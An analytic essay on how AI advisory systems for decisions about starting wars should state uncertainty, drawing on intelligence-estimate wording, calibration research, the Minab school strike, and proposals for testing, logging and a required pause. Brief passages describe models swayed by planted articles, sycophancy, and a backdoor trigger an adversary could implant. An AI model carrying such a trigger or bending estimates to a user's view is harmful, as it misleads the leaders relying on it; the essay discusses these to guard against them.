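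Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. Most respondents also put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, and Philip Reiner write that algorithms fail where the data is dirtiest, testing falls short and the stakes are highest. These are opinions and don't measure how often AI misleads leaders. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of AI, supported the survey.

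Washington met only some of these conditions in February 2026. President Trump had a conventional option and only hours to decide, but he was already inclined to attack, and American analysts had checked the Israeli case overnight. An additional AI assessment would probably have changed little. It would more likely have swayed the Israeli cabinet of late May 1967, which was evenly split, with an air strike ready and little time to spare. A confident forecast that the Egyptian aircraft would soon disperse might have brought the war forward by a week, and one that Egypt would not attack might have delayed it.

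The fictional president's cabinet could be in the same position by the third day. If its members are divided and every report in the folder depends on the same radar data, they cannot check the page against independent evidence. A report from someone near the repair depot, if the system had not already used it, would then help them more than another hour of argument.

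## How an advisory model should state its uncertainty

When a divided cabinet has only one source of evidence, the wording of an estimate can decide the vote. American intelligence officers had a problem with wording in March 1951, when they told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies should be considered a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the officers responsible, what odds they meant. Kent said about 65 per cent, which surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

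### Words for odds

*Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent's 1964 essay, begins with an officer describing a reconnaissance photograph. He says there is a new airfield at a certain spot, it is almost certainly military, and the country may lengthen the runways. The photograph shows the airfield. Its military purpose is a judgement, though the parked warplanes make it a strong one. Perhaps nobody can know whether the runways will be lengthened, because the other government may not have decided yet. The president's page mixes the same kinds of statement. The sensors recorded quiet radars, but when the network will return depends on engineers who may not know the date themselves.

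Kent proposed a short list of phrases with odds attached. He began with 11, found the distinctions between them too fine for the evidence, and cut the list to five. He reserved the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted no adjectives in front of it. Colleagues he called "poets" thought the list gave language a bogus precision, and he never got it printed in the estimates. American and British agencies now have official lists.

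| Kent, 1964 | American directive | British yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
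| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 5% or less |

The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies. The British scale comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The two differ slightly, so a 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

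The bands are also so wide that a single term can cover chances that lead to different decisions. The president who valued waiting at −80 needed a 0.28 chance of success to attack. Chances of 0.25 and 0.36 are both "unlikely" on the American scale, but only the second is high enough to favor attacking.

An advisory model that estimates an 85 per cent probability should report that number, because changing it to "highly likely" makes the estimate less precise without improving the evidence. The British government prefers words because most judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and numbers might make them look too precise. That worry is reasonable when the judgement is an analyst's hunch. Canada's intelligence assessment staff tried using numbers, "to great effect" according to a CIA review of Jeffrey Friedman's book *War and Chance*.

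### What readers make of words and numbers

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether readers understand the American scale. They showed 924 volunteers eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability the writer might have meant. The readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32 per cent on average when the sentences contained only words, and by 66 per cent when the official range followed the word in brackets. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, helped much less.

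The scoring harshly penalised answers that were narrower than the official range. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60 to 75 per cent scored only 60 per cent, because the official range is 55 to 80. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the answers without this penalty. The overlap was 82 per cent with brackets, 60 per cent with the linked table and 51 per cent with words alone. The three formats stayed in the same order, so an agency that prints its scale at the back of a report shouldn't expect it to help much.

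An advisory model may be able to state probabilities in numbers alone. In Mandel and Irwin's *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2023), an experiment with 1,202 people, numbers conveyed the intended meaning better than words did, and adding words to the numbers didn't help further.

Words can also imply advice the writer didn't intend. "There is a chance that the network is down" and "it is doubtful that the network is down" could both describe a 30 per cent probability, but the first sounds like encouragement. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers do the opposite. This is a strong argument for using numbers in advice about whether to go to war.

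*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals who received estimates as numbers were no more willing to support risky action than those who received them in words, and were more open to gathering further information. This is evidence against the usual objection that precise figures make leaders overconfident. But professionals who had to produce numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters. Friedman's later test of about 2,000 officials found similar overconfidence whether they used numbers or words, so it is uncertain whether producing numbers makes estimators more overconfident. In all these experiments, people read short texts and had nothing at stake.

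### Likelihood and analytic confidence

The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers confuse the two. The rule has not solved the problem, according to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers. Agencies define confidence differently, senior readers have found confidence statements confusing, and analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default.

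In the paper's example of a nonsensical statement, analysts say that one fictional country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this judgment. The CIA told President George W. Bush something very similar in 2007 about a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, had no real doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but he could report the programme only with low confidence because the CIA had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a bomb. According to Hayden, Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and that the United States would not strike. Israel destroyed the building that September.

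Hayden's statement made sense because his certainty came from general knowledge. There was hardly any other reason for Syria to build such a thing in secret. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, use the case to show that "confidence" covers several different things, and they propose separating three of them:

- how far the estimate rests on evidence about this case instead of prior assumptions;
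- how widely reasonable analysts could differ about it;
- how much new information could change it.

On the president's page, the evidence consists of three signs and one earlier changeover. Reasonable analysts could differ widely because they disagree about whether the crews are hiding, and one more satellite pass could change the estimate substantially. A label of "moderate confidence" would convey none of this. In an experiment by Friedman and Zeckhauser, the strength of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the potential for new information to change the estimate each separately influenced how national security professionals judged a proposed decision. In another, untrained people could distinguish the three. British analysts already provide some of this information. Alongside a rating of high, moderate or low, they state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where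 appropriate, what would reduce it.

### How a model's phrasing changes trust

Language models add a difficulty that Kent didn't face, because they can easily produce fluent explanations of any length. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people models' answers to factual questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to express more doubt where the model's internal confidence was lower, people's estimates came closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

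The length of an explanation is also poor evidence of how carefully the model reached its estimate. Sarfati and colleagues made a forecasting model answer without its usual written reasoning. It stated almost the same confidence as it did with reasoning, and two-thirds of the time it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by about two percentage points. An advisory system should therefore present its estimates in a fixed amount of space, so that a long explanation can't make a weak case look stronger.

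An advisory model's expressions of doubt may also have more effect when they are in the first person. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI system. When its answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal opening like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

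*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* reports that, in interviews and exercises, British decision-makers were more willing to trust an AI-derived finding when sources they could interpret without AI also supported it. That is sensible if the sources are independent, but the support would mean little if the human analyst had already read the model's output. The paper recommends official guidance on how to word the uncertainty in such findings.

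### What the page should tell the leader

The rules for American intelligence analysts already cover much of what an advisory model should do, and ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* refers to those rules when it addresses analytic bias. Some of the rules have much stronger evidence behind them than others.

A leader who sees a single probability may apply it to the whole war. Giving a probability for every link in the chain, and then their product, prevents this. The main weakness of this method is that the product can depend on how the staff choose the links. Suppose they split the 0.75 chance of avoiding effective retaliation into missiles, aircraft and cyberattacks, and reuse 0.75 for each. The chance of avoiding retaliation falls to 0.42, and the war looks much worse without any new evidence. The staff should fix the list of links before estimating any of them, and check that the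 estimates for the parts are consistent with the estimate for the whole.

An advisory model should give the base rate before the evidence, so that readers can see how strong the evidence must be to support the estimate. Suppose the neighbour's network is down in one week out of ten, usually for a day or two of maintenance. The odds of an outage are then 1 to 9 before considering the evidence. An estimate of 85 per cent means odds of nearly 6 to 1, so the three signs would have to be about 50 times as likely during an outage as at other times. For an estimate of 60 per cent, they would have to be about 14 times as likely. An officer can then question whether signs such as quiet radars and a busy depot are strong enough evidence. In a forecasting tournament for American intelligence, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that up to an hour of training, which included looking for comparable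 cases, made forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. The training also covered other techniques, so the improvement can't be attributed to base rates alone.

A page that recommends one date should show how many dates the system compared and what a typical date scored. The best-scoring of the 20 equally good dates appeared to have a 59 per cent chance, when its true chance was 40 per cent. A model can count the dates it searched, but not the earlier answers that staff discarded.

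An advisory model should estimate separately whether an adversary is weak now and how long the weakness will last, because the two estimates rest on different evidence. Quiet radars could mean either a two-day maintenance stop or a ten-day changeover, and the ten-day figure comes from a single earlier case. If this changeover is like that one, it is as likely to be shorter as longer, so the chance that the network stays down for the full ten days is about even, which the headline did not indicate.

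The directive tells analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations and to consider whether the adversary is hiding something or deceiving them. Friedman recommends that analysts always weigh several hypotheses, because the officials he tested were prone to believing false statements. Models should also be instructed to do this, since a single invented article usually swayed the model that Sarfati and colleagues tested.

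It is less clear that a formal procedure helps. In a 2018 study by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, analysts who used a standard method for comparing hypotheses were no more accurate than those who didn't. Averaging several analysts' estimates and adjusting them so that the probabilities added up properly worked much better. So an advisory model should give a probability for the possibility that the adversary is not vulnerable and change its main estimate accordingly, rather than leave that estimate at 85 per cent and add a paragraph saying that deception is possible.

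The model should state what evidence would change its estimate, so that the leader can judge whether to wait for it. Suppose a satellite can detect whether the radars' generators are warm. They would be cold in 90 per cent of outages, but in only 20 per cent of cases where the crews had merely switched off the radars. If the model initially puts the chance of an outage at 60 per cent, cold generators would raise it to 87 per cent and warm ones would lower it to 16 per cent. The president can then see that the satellite's next pass would be more useful than another meeting. If no available evidence could change the estimate much, the model should state that too.

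Finally, the model should sometimes refuse to give a number, as Kent did when he wrote only "possible". Most decision theorists would object that the leader has to act on some probability anyway, and may fill the gap with a worse one. If the model gives an honest range of 5 to 95 per cent, a busy reader may take the middle. Often the model can do better by leaving the probability of the unknown link blank and working out how high it would have to be for the attack to make sense, though sometimes no value would be high enough.

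### Where a trustworthy number could come from

These rules are of little use if the model's probabilities are wrong, and the probabilities language models state are often too high. Developers can improve them in several ways, but each requires something a war staff may not have.

One is to change what training rewards, so that a confident mistake costs more than a cautious one. A method that Sarfati and colleagues describe has the model state a probability p with each answer and subtracts the Brier penalty:

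reward = y − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer stated with 0.9 confidence now earns −0.81, while one stated with 0.2 confidence earns only −0.04. Another version trains the reasoning and the stated confidence with separate signals, because improving one can harm the other. When Sarfati and colleagues trained a small model this way and gave it unfamiliar competition mathematics, its stated confidence was off by 12.5 percentage points on average, even after a statistical correction. The method needs thousands of questions with known answers, which developers can get from mathematics or public events but not from past windows of vulnerability.

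A readout of the model's internal state, the small program that outperformed Eternis-Forecaster's stated probabilities, has the same limitation. Its calibration error on the questions from Al Jazeera was 0.140, about three times its error on familiar ones. It also requires access to the network's internal numbers, which a ministry that rents a model over the internet usually won't have. The readout may be most useful for showing an analyst when a report influenced the forecast more than the written reasoning suggests. When removing a news article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, the readout shifted in the same direction as the forecast 79 per cent of the time.

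Repeated sampling needs no special access to the model. The staff ask the same question ten times and treat the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. That share depends partly on the model's temperature setting. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the temperature, agreement among ten answers fell from 66 to 30 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed near 37 per cent. A staff could therefore double the model's apparent confidence by lowering the temperature. Because a model's answers share most of their errors, even perfect agreement may only mean that the model makes the same mistake every time.

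*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an attempt to train a small model to state its own success rate over ten attempts. The planned version failed because the training examples left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly all of them showed high confidence. With those questions included, the model's stated confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it was almost always either 5 or 95 per cent, and answers given at 95 per cent were right only 77 per cent of the time. The model also answered fewer questions correctly than before. A president would learn more from a stated confidence of 70 per cent that matched how often the model was right.

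Staff can also use sampling to detect sycophancy, by varying the opinion expressed in the question and checking whether the estimate changes. A model that gives every minister the same wrong estimate would still pass this test. In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training models directly to give the same answer whatever view the user expresses, though they acknowledge that such training has made sycophancy worse in some experiments.

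Conformal prediction uses a system's past errors to put a range around its next forecast. Suppose the staff have forecasts and actual repair times for 19 earlier outages, and the worst forecast was off by four days. If the new outage is comparable to the old ones, its forecast error is as likely as any of the others to be the largest of the 20, so there is a one-in-20 chance that it will exceed four days. The staff can therefore report a ten-day forecast as "six to fourteen days" and expect to be right 95 per cent of the time. This works however bad the forecasting model is, because larger past errors produce a wider range.

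The method is attractive because it makes the lack of data visible. With nine earlier cases, the staff could promise at most a 90 per cent chance of being right, and with one case, at most 50 per cent. But the promise holds only if the new case resembles the old ones, and a changeover during a crisis may not. It also applies only to the average over many forecasts. If the staff pick out the forecast that looks most favourable, its chance of being right may be much lower than 95 per cent.

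### The air-defence page, rewritten

A bad version of the president's page might read as follows.

> The neighbour's air-defence network is down and will stay down for ten days (85 per cent confidence). Radar emissions have fallen, radar vehicles are at the repair depot and orders for spare parts have surged. This pattern matches an earlier software changeover. The network will return stronger. The next ten days are a rare opportunity to act on favourable terms. Deception is possible.

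A better version is longer, but its first two sentences would do for a president with half a minute.

> We can't yet tell whether the neighbour's air-defence network is down or its crews are hiding their radars, but a satellite pass on Thursday should help to settle it. We put the chance that the network is down at 60 per cent, compared with 10 in an ordinary week. Informed analysts could defend anything from 43 to 77, depending on how likely they think hiding is. Three of the system's 50 indicators looked odd, which happens by chance about once a year. The crews may also be preparing an ambush. The only earlier software changeover took ten days, and this one is as likely to be shorter as longer. Ordinary maintenance takes a day or two. The air force gives itself an 80 per cent chance of exploiting an outage in time if it lasts ten days. On our central estimate, the plan therefore has at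 most a 48 per cent chance of working, before we count retaliation or anything after the first week. We have no basis for a number on those, but states that started wars since 1945 won about a third of them. We can't tell from this evidence whether there will be another chance to attack. If the generators are cold on Thursday, we would raise the chance of an outage to 87 per cent, and if they are warm, we would lower it to 16.

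The 60 per cent already includes the 30 per cent chance that the crews are hiding, so an official who cuts every caveat still passes on the right number. In the earlier chain of reports, an analyst could delete the caveat about hiding and leave a false figure of 85 per cent.

The president who put the loss from waiting at 10 needed a 56 per cent chance of success. A ceiling of 48 per cent on that chance rules out the attack for that president, without anyone having to guess about retaliation. A one-in-ten chance of the attack working after a link broke would raise the ceiling only to 53 per cent, which is still too low. But if hiding is as unlikely as the most sceptical analysts think, the ceiling is 61 per cent, so the disagreement about hiding matters and Thursday's pass is worth waiting for. A president who put the loss from waiting at 80 would need at least a 58 per cent chance that both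 missing links hold. Nothing on the page supports assuming a chance that high, or believing that this is the last chance to attack.

The 30 per cent on the better page is still a guess, and the generator test depends on engineers being right about how radar crews behave.

### Whether leaders would listen

The analysts Kent called "poets" argued that many readers want only the general idea and don't notice precise wording. It was a good argument, and Kent accepted it, though he deplored it. In *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, Broniatowski (2019) builds on research suggesting that people decide mainly on the gist, the bottom-line meaning of what they have read, and he urges analysts to convey it. A president who reads a page of probabilities may remember only "they're weak". An advisory model should therefore write the gist itself and include the uncertainty in it. "We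 can't tell whether they are weak or hiding" is as short and easy to remember as "they're weak", and the American directive already instructs analysts to put their main message first.

Leaders also have reason to suspect that caveats protect the author. "Deception is possible" can never be proved wrong and could appear on every page the system produces. Kent warned that readers stop paying attention when they see a stream of trivial possibilities, and habitually choosing "moderate" confidence has probably had the same effect. A caveat is harder to dismiss as self-protection if it includes a number and a test that could show the author was wrong. Using numbers needn't make the author less credible, either. Collins and Mandel found that numbers made forecasters more credible than words did when an event they had called unlikely happened anyway, and less credible when it didn't. For events the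 forecasters had called likely, the format made no difference.

Al-Kibar shows that a statement about weak evidence can reach a president and affect his decision, at least when his own policy makes clear how to act on it. Bush had said he would use force only against an imminent threat, so "low confidence" meant he should not attack. A government could make the consequences of weak evidence clear in advance by deciding, before a crisis, what evidence it would require for a preventive attack.

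Plain wording can also fail, as the CIA director's blunt judgment on regime change in Iran did in February 2026. Better wording is more useful to a minister who hasn't decided yet. Brief training can also help. In Friedman's study, two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. But that result comes from survey questions, and a minister reading a model's advice during a crisis would be under much more pressure.

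## Testing, records and rules for advisory systems

Careful wording in an AI system's advice helps a leader only if someone has tested the system and can later check whether it was right. Few rules require such tests or checks for advice on starting a war, because governments wrote most of their military AI rules with weapons in mind.

### What existing rules cover

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, points out that the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon and only determines which systems need an extra review. The system behind the president's page doesn't fire weapons, so it doesn't need that review.

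The directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this omission a critical gap. They think officials have neglected such software because a person still makes the decision, although the system has shaped the choice before that person sees it. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

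In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) urged the Pentagon to settle how the directive applies to AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders, since they don't clearly fit its categories. The memorandum also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. That policy could apply to intelligence tools even if the directive still covered only weapons.

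New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) reports that the memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's policy. A 2024 framework issued under that policy had barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. Such a warning might have helped the officers who planned to board the Chinese ship.

Suppliers can't easily set their own limits on how the government uses their models. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, say the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. MeriTalk reports only that agencies may end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's aims. On either reading, a company that stopped its model from assessing preventive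 wars would risk losing its government contracts.

The American-led declaration on military AI of 2023 is broader than the directive because its text refers to military AI in general, though diplomats discussed it mainly in connection with weapons. Under the declaration, states should test systems for clearly defined uses, keep their methods and data auditable, and train users to resist automation bias. An early version also included human control over every step critical to "informing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, which would have covered some advice, but the final text left this out. The declaration is voluntary, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

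A 2024 directive from Britain's defence ministry covers AI throughout the ministry's work and makes a senior officer in each of its organisations responsible for AI there. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither text sets a special standard for advice on whether to start a war.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the elementary school in Minab shows how old information can pass through a modern system. O'Connor puts the civilian death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed.

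American intelligence had once classified the building as a naval facility. Staff missed the analyst's 2019 note, which was in a digital tool that, The Decoder reports, had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The school had its own website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times.

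There were failures besides the missing link. The platform for developing targets already had alerts prompting staff to recheck outdated intelligence. Three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. American doctrine also includes an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it.

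Accounts differ on how much AI is to blame for the Minab school strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who blamed people. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Both accounts could be right if people left a false entry in the database and Maven then drew on it. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

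After the strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, as The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for updating old targets before a strike.

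These changes would probably help prevent another strike like the one in Minab, because a school's website would contradict a database entry that lists the site as a naval base. But Maven can't correct the official databases, so another tool could still use the same false entry. It also can't make officers act on its flags, and the officers who planned the Minab strike reportedly ignored the alerts they had. If the new check wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 valid targets on the first day of a war, hurried reviewers would have 50 false alarms to clear.

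The remedy would help even less with the president's page, because no website or satellite image can show how long the neighbour's engineers will need or whether its government would keep fighting. Checking the intelligence again could reveal that a report about spare parts was out of date, but the forecast of a ten-day outage would still rest on one earlier changeover.

### Tests on crises the model may remember

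Testers can give an advisory system the files from a past crisis and compare its estimate with what happened, but a language model was probably trained on accounts of how the crisis ended. If they ask whether Iraq will defeat Iran in 1980, the model can recall the answer instead of forecasting it.

Testers can change the names and dates of a past crisis, but a revolutionary government that has purged its officers and is holding foreign diplomats hostage is easy to recognise. Suppose a model recognises 40 per cent of the disguised crises and gets all of them right, but gets only 60 per cent of the others right. It will score 76 per cent, although its accuracy in a new crisis is likely to be nearer 60. Testers could ask the model to name each case, then discard the cases it identifies. This would remove the worst of the problem, but the model's answers may still depend on training text about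 cases it cannot name.

A model can't have learned the outcome of a crisis that began after its training ended. The tests on the 2026 war in the Middle East relied on this, but few such crises are available. Some researchers have instead trained small models only on text from before a certain year. Those models can't have learned what came later, but they are not the systems a ministry would use.

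A ministry's secret archive is probably its best source of hidden test cases. The ministry could ask the system whether a particular radar battery returned to service by the 15th of the month. The answer may never have been public. Hundreds of such questions would show how well the system judges outages and repair times. The sample should include ordinary weeks in which a rival's radars went quiet and nothing followed, because a system tested only on famous crises could score well by always predicting trouble.

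Such a test would still not measure how well a system forecasts retaliation or victory. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, warned in a 2025 report on decision-support systems that data about war is scarce and that AI tends to fail in settings unlike its training data. It also listed "What will the enemy do?" among the questions that nobody can answer with full certainty. A good score on repairs should therefore not count as a reason to trust the system's other forecasts.

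Testers can run some useful tests without knowing how the real situation turned out. They can check whether adding "this is our last chance" to a file changes the estimate of whether the radars are down, and whether the system flags a planted claim that the neighbour can't retaliate. They can also remove the report on the earlier changeover, which should make the forecast of the repair time much less certain. A failure on any of these tests shows that the system handles evidence badly, but a system that passes them all may still be wrong about the neighbour.

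Rosen and Anderson-Samways want tests like these to take place in realistic simulated "military ranges", including under time pressure. They also warn that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a certain trigger appears. Ordinary tests probably wouldn't contain the trigger, so a ministry would also need to control who can alter the model and its training data.

### What to record and how to score it

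A record should let someone who was not in the room reconstruct how the page was produced. It would include the model version, the exact question, the documents the system used and their dates, and every answer, including the ones staff discarded. It would also show how people changed the wording before the page reached the leader. A reviewer could then see that the system had compared 20 dates, or that the minister's office had treated the outage as fact in its question.

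Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also preserve the model's written reasoning. It is worth keeping but is weaker evidence than the inputs, because experiments by Sarfati and colleagues showed that a forecast can depend on a report even when that dependence is not apparent from the reasoning. With the inputs and the same version of the model, a reviewer can remove one document, rerun the question several times and see whether the estimate usually changes.

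Records also carry risks. A log of what a president's staff ask about a neighbour's weaknesses would be valuable to that neighbour's spies. Officials who expect an inquiry may ask their real questions by telephone instead. Restricting access to the log would reduce the risk of spying, but it could also keep out the people who should be checking it.

To score forecasts, staff have to fix each question before they know the answer. "The network will be down" is too vague, but an office that didn't produce the forecast can judge whether "Radar emissions will stay below half their usual level until noon on the 14th" was right. That office would calculate Brier scores for the system, the analysts and a simple base rate. If the system couldn't beat the base rate over a few hundred forecasts, staff would have little reason to use it.

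An attack interrupts this scoring, because no one can observe when the bombed radars would have come back into service. Staff can partly avoid this problem by forecasting events due before the attack, such as whether crews will move their batteries by Tuesday. Windows that a leader passes up are also useful for scoring, because staff can then see how long the neighbour's repairs take. Intelligence officers should keep watching after the cabinet has lost interest, and perhaps reopen the file years later if a defector or an archive reveals the answer.

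Larry Lewis, who used to advise the Pentagon on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The Minab inquiry shows how easily that check can stall. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but months later military leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). An official told CNN that the delay reflected a need to examine failures going back years. Brian Hudson complains in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave civilian harm. If reviews started automatically, the decision to begin one would not depend on the people whose work it examines.

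### Who may use the system and for what

CSET made five recommendations to commanders:

- set the time, place and context in which people may use a system;
- train operators, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations;
- certify units regularly and share performance figures with data specialists;
- appoint an officer for responsible AI in each unit;
- document flaws in the systems and mistakes by users, as the services already do with accidents.

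A ministry could adapt most of these for advice to leaders. An examination might give a staff officer 20 minutes to find an error planted in a page. Certification could lapse whenever the supplier changed the model or the neighbour replaced its radars, because either change would make the old test results less relevant.

Limits on use could include which questions the system may answer. It might be allowed to estimate whether a network is down, but have to answer "we have not tested this" when someone asks for the chance of winning a war. This would stop an untested number from reaching the president with the authority of a tested one. Staff could easily evade the limit by asking several permitted questions and multiplying the answers, or by asking which night would be best for a raid, though the record of questions would at least show that they had done so.

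Rosen and Anderson-Samways would make one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force. They would also require legal review of advisory systems as a "means or method of warfare". Both proposals fit targeting better than the president's decision. Lawyers in such reviews ask whether forces can use a tool lawfully in a war, not whether the war itself would be lawful. The equivalents for the president's page would be an official's signature on the estimate and a separate legal opinion on the attack.

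### A second team

A government could also assign a second team to argue that the adversary isn't vulnerable. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit for this kind of dissent after the surprise attack of 1973. The unit still existed when Hamas's attack surprised Israel in October 2023, so such a team doesn't guarantee that leaders will listen. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people told to play devil's advocate stimulated less fresh thinking than people who really disagreed.

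Language models make the assignment easier to fake, because they can write a fluent case against any estimate in seconds. The second team should therefore estimate the probability itself from the raw evidence, without seeing the first team's figure. If one team arrives at 85 per cent and the other at 45, the president learns that the evidence is consistent with both. Giving the second team a different AI model would add little, because leading models share many errors. It would be more useful to include people with other sources, such as someone who has worked with the neighbour's radar crews.

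### The cost of a required pause

A required pause before irreversible action would give the second team time to work. A government might decide in advance to wait at least 72 hours, and until new evidence has arrived, before starting a war based on a reported weakness.

Commanders have a serious objection to anything that slows them down. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, praised AI in March 2026 for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", as O'Connor reports. A crew facing a ballistic missile can't wait for a second opinion, and delaying a strike on a launcher may let it fire again and kill more people. Testing can also lead to deaths if it keeps a better tool out of use.

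Most of the proposals address this by separating tasks that delay a decision from those that don't. Testing and certification come before the crisis, logging happens automatically, and scoring comes afterwards. Only the second team and the pause take time during the crisis, and a government could require them only for decisions to start a war. Responses to an attack already under way would be exempt, as would steps that leaders can reverse, such as calling up reserves. The American air force's planning cycle already takes three or four days, so a second team could often work while the pilots prepare. The team will have less time if AI shortens the cycle.

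The invented president's values show how much delay can be worth. Waiting was worth −80, and an immediate attack was worth about −61 if there was an 85 per cent chance that the network was down. Suppose a pause settles whether the network is down, but some real windows close in the meantime and the staff can see when they have. Pausing is still better than attacking at once unless more than about 35 per cent of the real windows close. If the chance of an outage is only 60 per cent, as on the rewritten page, attacking at once is worth −87, which is worse than the −80 from losing the window altogether.

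Those figures don't cover a leader who believes the enemy is about to strike. Waiting could then mean losing aircraft or thousands of lives, and the evidence may be just as uncertain. Dispersing aircraft and putting air defences on alert would reduce the damage from a strike while staff check the warning, though these steps may alarm the other side.

Exceptions can also make a rule ineffective. Breaking Defense notes that under Directive 3000.09, the deputy defence secretary can waive most of the weapons review "in cases of urgent military need". A closing window always looks urgent, so the same exception would exempt nearly every decision the pause was meant to cover. A stricter version could require the official who grants a waiver to write down what harm they expect from waiting and why, and to add that forecast to the record so it can be scored later.

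Sometimes the pause would forfeit a real advantage. In February 2026, a 72-hour pause would have made the United States and Israel miss their chance to strike the meeting at which they killed Khamenei. It would also have given President Trump three more days to consider his negotiators' report that a nuclear agreement might be possible. Unless Congress had put the rule into law, he could have waived it, because a president can waive rules that only presidents have made.
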